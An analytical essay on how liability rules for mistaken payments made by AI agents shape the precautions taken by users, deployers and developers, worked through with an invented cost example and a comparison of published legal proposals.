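A deployer can have its agent check every payment against its invoice, and a firm can have staff re-read their instructions before sending them. Both precautions cost money, and a party that will not bear the loss from a mistake has little reason to pay to prevent it. Economists who study accident law therefore judge a rule by the behaviour it encourages. A rule that seems fair after a loss may still be poor if it leaves someone with no reason to be careful.

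### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimize the total cost of accidents and precautions. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) describe this total as also including the costs of insurance and of running the legal system. One way to approach this goal is to place each loss on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, whom Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. This is the same idea as the least-cost avoider in *Evra*. Calabresi and Hirschoff used it to support a test for strict liability, under which a party pays for the losses it causes even if it was careful, whereas under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless.

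Looking for one party to avoid the loss works badly when two parties can each reduce the risk. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared strict liability and negligence by the incentives they create, leaving aside legal costs and risk aversion. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, explains that strict liability gives the injurer a strong reason to be careful but gives a fully compensated victim none. Under negligence, both have a reason to be careful, because the victim bears whatever loss remains once the injurer has taken enough care.

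People also choose how much of a risky activity to do. In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) give the example of a driver, who can reduce the chance of an accident by driving sober or by driving less. Courts can usually judge whether someone drove carefully, but rarely whether the trip was worth making. How much people drive therefore depends largely on who bears the residual loss, the loss that occurs even when everyone is careful. According to Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle*, neither strict liability nor negligence reliably leads both sides to the best choices, even in theory.

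In 1987 Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin applied this kind of reasoning to consumer payments, using three principles that Facciolo summarises in *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses*. Loss spreading favours placing a loss on a party, such as a bank, that can distribute it among many customers. Loss reduction favours placing it on the party that can prevent it. Loss imposition favours simple rules because they reduce the cost of deciding who must pay and making them do so.

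Cooter and Rubin concluded that a bank should bear the loss from an invalid payment if it alone could have reduced that loss. If the customer could also have taken precautions, the two should share the loss, with a fairly low limit on the customer's share. Neither party's share would depend on whether anyone had been careless. This rule suits forged and stolen payments, which a customer can do little to stop, but it suits mistyped instructions less well because only the customer knows what they meant to type.

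### One wrong instruction in a thousand

An invented example shows how these rules can work for an AI agent, since real figures are hard to find. According to *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' work before payments clear, there is no historical rate for how often agents settle payments for the wrong thing. Its calculations therefore cover rates from 0.5 to 20 percent.

Suppose one instruction in 1,000 is wrong and each wrong instruction costs $10,000, so the expected loss is $10 per instruction. Re-reading an instruction costs the user $2 of time and catches 60 percent of errors. A check by the agent costs its deployer $0.55 and catches half of the errors that reach it.

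| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss remaining | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Re-reading alone | $2.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| The agent's check alone | $0.55 | $5.00 | $5.55 |
| Both | $2.55 | $2.00 | $4.55 |

A court looking for a single cheapest avoider would choose the deployer, because the check alone costs less in total than re-reading alone. But using both precautions saves another dollar, as long as the check catches errors that the user misses. If it mostly caught the same obvious slips as the user, it might not be worth running after the user had re-read the instruction. In this example, it has to catch at least 14 percent of the remaining errors to justify its cost.

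If the user bears every loss, the user re-reads, because $2 of time prevents $6 of expected loss, or $3 if the agent also runs its check. The deployer has little reason to spend 55 cents on a check that protects the user's money, so the total cost is $6. If the deployer bears every loss, it runs the check, but the user has no financial reason to re-read, and the total cost is $5.55.

Dividing the loss equally doesn't solve the problem. When the agent runs its check, re-reading reduces the expected loss by $3, from $5 to $2. A user who bears half the loss saves only $1.50, and so still won't spend $2 on re-reading. A fixed division leads to both precautions only if the user bears between about 67 and 72 percent of each loss, and a legislature could not identify so narrow a range in advance. The low limit that Cooter and Rubin favoured would protect users well but would not make re-reading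 worthwhile for them here.

A rule like section 4A-205 does better. Under that section, the customer bears the loss from their own mistake unless the bank skipped an agreed check that would have caught it. Suppose the same rule applied between a user and a deployer that had promised to run the check. Skipping the check would save the deployer 55 cents but make it liable for half of the $4 in expected losses that get past a careful user, so the deployer would run it.

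The user bears the losses from errors that the check would have missed, whether or not the deployer runs it. Re-reading reduces those losses from $5 to $2, so the user re-reads too, and the total cost falls to $4.55. A court applying this rule needs to know whether the deployer ran the check, which a log can show, but not whether the user re-read the instruction, which usually leaves no record.

### When the deployer promises no check

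A deployer can avoid such a rule by not promising any check, just as a bank can avoid section 4A-205. The user then bears every loss, the deployer saves its 55 cents, and the total cost returns to $6.

The rule also depends on proof that the skipped check would have caught the error. This is easy to prove if the check is a fixed rule, such as holding any payment larger than its invoice, because anyone can rerun the check afterwards. It is much harder if the check is done by a language model that catches about half of errors. A court might never find it more likely than not that the model would have caught a particular mistake, so the deployer could skip the check without having to pay for the loss. A legislature could prevent this by presuming that a skipped check would have worked, though deployers might respond by promising even less.

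In principle, users could buy the promise they want. For a user who re-reads, the agent's check reduces the expected loss from $4 to $2, so it is worth up to $2. If a deployer charged $1 for it, both would be better off. Gabison and Xian (2025) apply this reasoning, from the economist Ronald Coase, to AI agents in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. Providers may resist open-ended liability because they cannot anticipate how customers will use their agents. Contracts can divide the risk, but Gabison and Xian think legislators and courts must first clarify who is liable when there is no agreement.

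Such a bargain also requires the user to know how often mistakes happen. Suppose a firm believes it gives one wrong instruction in 10,000, when the true rate is one in 1,000. It would value the check at only 50 cents and re-reading at just 60 cents, so it would refuse to pay even what the check costs and wouldn't re-read either. Each instruction would then cost $10 on average, even though the firm bore every loss itself. A deployer that handles payments for thousands of customers is more likely to know the true rate.

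Users may be equally poor judges of an agent's quality. Herbosch accepts that competition could reward better agents if customers were well informed, but doubts that developers can fully inform them about behaviour the developers themselves cannot predict. Gabison and Xian add that a user who discovers a defect may be unable to fix it. These are good reasons to doubt that competition alone will protect users enough, though it can produce some protection, such as American Express's promise to cover certain agents' errors.

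The history of payment cards gives some support to this view. In *Private Disordering*, Levitin (2011) wanted stronger antitrust enforcement against card networks' restrictions on merchants' pricing, so that each payment system's costs, including fraud, would be subject to market pressure. But Levitin also defended the federal limits on consumers' losses from unauthorised card payments.

The rules could leave users some choice. Gillette and Walt (2008), in *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems*, suggest that parties might prefer a small number of payment methods, each with its own default rules. A deployer could similarly sell a cheap plan without a check and a more expensive one that refunds any duplicate payment. Western Union's customers made a similar choice when they decided whether to pay for a repeated telegram. Offering a choice works well for a firm that knows how often it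 makes mistakes, but the overconfident firm in the example would choose the cheap plan.

### Users: care and amount of use

Users who bear their own losses have a reason to re-read instructions and to use the agent only when it is worth the risk. Suppose delegating a payment saves a firm $3 of staff time, after allowing for the mistakes its staff would have made. Delegation costs $4.55 in total even with both precautions, so the firm should make that payment itself. If the firm bears the remaining losses, re-reading and those losses cost it $4, which is more than the $3 it saves, so it has no reason to delegate.

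If the deployer bears the losses and charges a flat monthly fee, the firm will delegate the payment anyway, because each additional mistake costs it nothing. Charging for each payment would correct this if the price included the expected loss. A deployer that charges for each payment but bears no losses earns more when customers delegate more payments, including those they would have done better to make themselves.

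Sharing the residual loss might improve both sides' choices. Carbonara and colleagues describe research showing that sharing need not make the parties less careful if they split only losses that occur when both were careful. A careless party would bear the whole loss, so each would still have a full incentive to take care. Many economists had earlier opposed dividing losses because they thought it would make everyone less careful.

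It is hard to limit loss sharing to users who re-read carefully. A log can show that an employee had a confirmation screen open for eight seconds, but not whether they compared the figures. If a court cannot tell who was careful, the main way to encourage re-reading is to leave users with enough of the loss to make it worthwhile.

Ronald Mann, quoted by Facciolo, suggests that the "hassle" of reversing a charge may be enough to keep consumers attentive even when they bear none of the loss. This is plausible for precautions that take a second. But in the invented example, when the agent's check is running and the deployer pays for every mistake, the user would have to value avoiding the hassle at almost $6,700 for re-reading to be worthwhile.

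People may also fail to notice the losses they bear. Facciolo recounts a comment on a security blog by someone who went through their late mother's bank account and found a $75 monthly charge from a pornography site. The charge had gone unnoticed for five years. Users can miss charges even more easily when an agent makes many small purchases, so they may need alerts about unusual payments as well as the right to complain.

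### Deployers: confirmations and spending limits

Deployers decide when an agent interrupts its user. With the error rate and precautions in the example, the best choice depends on how much a mistake would cost:

| Cost of a mistake | Precautions worth taking |
|---|---|
| Less than $1,100 | Neither |
| $1,100 to about $6,700 | The agent's check alone |
| More than about $6,700 | The agent's check and re-reading by the user |

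A deployer that bears every loss may ask for confirmation much more often than this, because confirming uses the customer's time instead of the deployer's money. If one $20 purchase in 1,000 is a complete waste, a confirmation that catches 60 percent of the mistakes saves the deployer a little over one cent per purchase. The deployer could take up $2 worth of the customer's time to get that saving, at least until irritated customers left.

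This is a serious objection to strict liability, but the result depends on whether pressing "confirm" moves the loss to the user. If it does, the deployer benefits from every confirmation, including those nobody reads. If the deployer remains liable, it has a reason to make confirmations effective and to avoid needless ones, which would cost it money by making users less attentive. In the invented example, with the agent's check running, re-reading is no longer worth $2 when users catch fewer than 40 percent of errors.

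Yao recognises that users may get used to confirmation screens and calls for experiments to test them. Under Yao's proposal, switching off confirmations could count against a user who made an informed and specific choice to do so after a warning proportionate to the risk. A general instruction to act autonomously would not excuse a deployer for every serious act that followed. This would give deployers a reason to explain which risks the user is accepting instead of putting one broad waiver in the setup screen.

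Liability also affects the default spending limits that deployers set. A deployer that bears no losses and earns a fee on each payment has a reason to set high limits, while a liable deployer has a reason to set them so low that they interrupt ordinary work. Users usually know best what they normally spend, but they need a limit that the agent checks when it commits their money.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to a price above the new limit. The company corrected its specification error in time, so the final purchase is an execution error. Leaving the whole loss with the company because it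 made the first mistake would give the deployer no reason to make its agent recheck its authority.

The paper suggests asking the buyer to confirm the final deal or having the marketplace provide a cooling-off period. A cooling-off period would give the buyer time to notice an error, but the seller would have to hold the stock until it ended. The wait seems reasonable for an order of servers, but much less so for concert tickets on the day of the show.

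### Logs and the user's mistake

Deployers also have mixed incentives about what to record. *Operational Agency* (2026), which proposes a way to divide fault over AI systems, would treat a developer as knowing about any risk identified in its tool's logs or its internal assessments. That would discourage developers from ignoring known faults, but might also encourage them to look for fewer. *Studco* gives American banks a similar incentive to leave warnings unread.

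Yao's proposal would make keeping no log risky too. If the party that controlled the logging kept incomplete or selective records, a court could infer that the missing evidence was unfavourable to that party or require it to disprove the claim.

The user may need the deployer's log even in a dispute with a merchant. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests how well merchants' websites work for agents, the agent may have the only record of the terms the website displayed. If the deployer deletes that record, the user may be unable to prove that the merchant advertised the booking as refundable.

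If deployers pay for execution errors and users pay for specification errors, deployers have a reason to describe every failure as the user's mistake. A deployer could ask its customer to authorise "any payment the agent considers appropriate", so that almost nothing falls outside the instruction. It could have the agent rewrite each request and ask the user to approve the new version. It could also have the agent warn about every payment, and later point out that the user ignored the warning.

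Users, by contrast, are tempted to blame the agent. Someone who mistyped a sum may claim that the agent changed it, and someone who regrets a purchase may say they never wanted it. A copy of the user's original words, stored separately from the agent's interpretation, helps to check both claims. Ideally, neither side could alter the copy.

Even an honest description of the user's mistake may not settle who is liable. *Operational Agency* recognises that a user's deliberate evasion of good safeguards can relieve the developer of liability, but notes that manufacturers must design for reasonably foreseeable misuse. Typing an extra zero is surely among the most foreseeable mistakes with a payment agent. A court could hold the user responsible for that mistake and still ask why the deployer had no inexpensive way to catch it.

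Courts may also assess fault differently when a small difference decides whether the victim recovers anything. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors' decisions about AI systems, cites research by Best and Donohue on actual juries. In some American states, victims who are mostly at fault recover nothing. Juries there were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50 percent than juries in states that reduce compensation in proportion to fault. In the invented example, leaving the user with 70 percent of the loss leads both the user and the deployer to take precautions. But if a 70 percent share of fault bars the whole claim, the deployer pays nothing and has no reason to run its check.

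### Developers and toolmakers

A developer can reduce mistakes by training its model to notice contradictions and ask useful questions. Making the developer liable may have little effect if it can charge its customers more. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies AI to other businesses and becomes liable for accidents. Liability increases safety investment directly but reduces it indirectly, and the nature of the safety costs determines which effect is larger. In one case, the company passes the cost of its liability on through higher fees, and nobody invests more than before.

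The liable provider in the model also wants its business customers to invest a minimum amount in safety, so it bargains with them over that minimum as well as fees. A developer of payment agents might similarly insist that deployers reuse the order number when they retry a payment. This could prevent the duplicate in Case 4 more cheaply than training the AI model further.

Making only the deployer liable could also influence the developer, because the deployer would have a reason to pay more for a model that made fewer costly mistakes. Deployers can usually compare models better than individual users can, since they can test them on thousands of payments. But a small deployer may have to accept whatever terms a large developer offers.

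Liability rules can also leave out other companies entirely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a party that isn't exposed to a loss will invest too little in preventing it. In its example, a person who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, but the designer of the retrieval or memory system that caused the error is not. In Case 3, the accounting company might have built a search tool that shows the agent only one of the two open invoices. If the firm bears the whole loss because an employee approved the payment, the accounting company has no financial reason to add a count of matching invoices. The deployer could give it a reason by requiring compensation for such errors in their contract.

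### Small deployers and large losses

Liability has little effect on a company that cannot pay. In a survey of accident law, Shavell lists this "judgment-proof problem" among the field's main topics. Suppose the deployer in the invented example is liable for every loss but can pay only $1,000 of each $10,000. Running the check would then save it at most 50 cents per instruction, less than the 55 cents the check costs. The rule would not make the deployer careful, and the user would bear most of the loss.

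A single bug can cause many losses at once. If an update causes an agent to duplicate a $10,000 payment for each of 500 customers, the deployer owes $5 million in a single day. The deployer may therefore need insurance even if it could easily pay for an occasional mistake.

*Delegation Rights* suggests requiring providers of high-risk agents to carry insurance or post a bond before they can obtain certification. Either would give users a source of compensation, but the cost could keep small competitors out of the market. Insurance may also weaken a deployer's reason to prevent losses. To counter this, Yao proposes lower premiums for companies with good confirmation steps and logs.

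Insurers could then encourage precautions that users cannot easily inspect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which concerns developers of the most advanced AI systems, argues that such regulation generally works better when liability does not depend on fault, because the insured company has fewer legal arguments for avoiding payment and therefore more reason to prevent the loss. The argument mainly concerns harm to outsiders. It also applies to duplicate payments, but less strongly to typing errors, which are harder to insure.

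### How the published proposals divide the loss

Most proposals would treat the typed zero in Case 1 and the duplicate in Case 4 differently. The table applies them to these cases, although some of them concern other kinds of loss:

| Proposal | Basis for dividing the loss | Case 1: typed zero | Case 4: duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooter and Rubin | Fixed shares without an inquiry into fault | The provider, apart from a small share for the user | The provider, if it alone could have prevented the duplicate |
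| Herbosch | Strict liability for the developer, reduced by its customer's responsibility | Mostly the user | Developer |
| Yao | Who controlled the method, and whether the product had suitable safeguards | User, unless a missing safeguard was a defect | Developer or deployer |
| *Delegation Rights* | Who could best prevent, monitor or control the risk | Not expressly assigned | Agent's provider |
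| *Operational Agency* | Relative fault, given what the parties could know about the system | Possibly shared, since the slip was foreseeable | Mostly the developer |

Herbosch gives the most weight to information. In his proposal, when a developer tells customers more about an agent's limits, those who choose to rely on it should take more care and bear a larger share of responsibility. This rewards developers for giving useful warnings and making agents easier to understand. It could also reward them for long lists of warnings that nobody reads, unless courts consider whether the information helped the customer.

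*Delegation Rights* extends responsibility beyond the user and the agent's provider, including to some parties that would otherwise have none. A certifier would be responsible for grossly negligent reviews, and a platform for carelessness in its own basic security. But its general principle of assigning responsibility to the party best placed to control a risk gives no clear answer when the user could have re-read the instruction and the deployer could have checked it.

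Facciolo favours giving consumers and small businesses strong protection against unauthorised payments, through rules based on the credit card system. That approach could be extended fairly easily to an agent's duplicate payment, because the user never asked for the second payment. Covering a mistyped sum would be a larger step, because the user did ask the agent to pay that amount.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes a 2026 Colorado law that divides responsibility between AI developers and deployers in certain discrimination claims according to their relative fault. The law doesn't cover mistaken payments or a user's share of the blame. In the United States, the proposals based on tort law are limited by the economic loss rule, which generally restricts tort claims for purely financial losses, so applying them to payment errors would probably require new legislation or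 contract terms.

The cost of resolving disputes may matter as much as the choice of principle. In the invented example, one instruction in 5,000 still causes a loss when both parties take precautions. If every such loss led to a dispute that cost the two sides a total of $5,000, this would add an average of $1 per instruction and cancel the dollar saved by having both precautions instead of the agent's check alone. A simple rule that produces slightly less care could therefore be cheaper than a precise one that requires lawyers and experts to examine every log.
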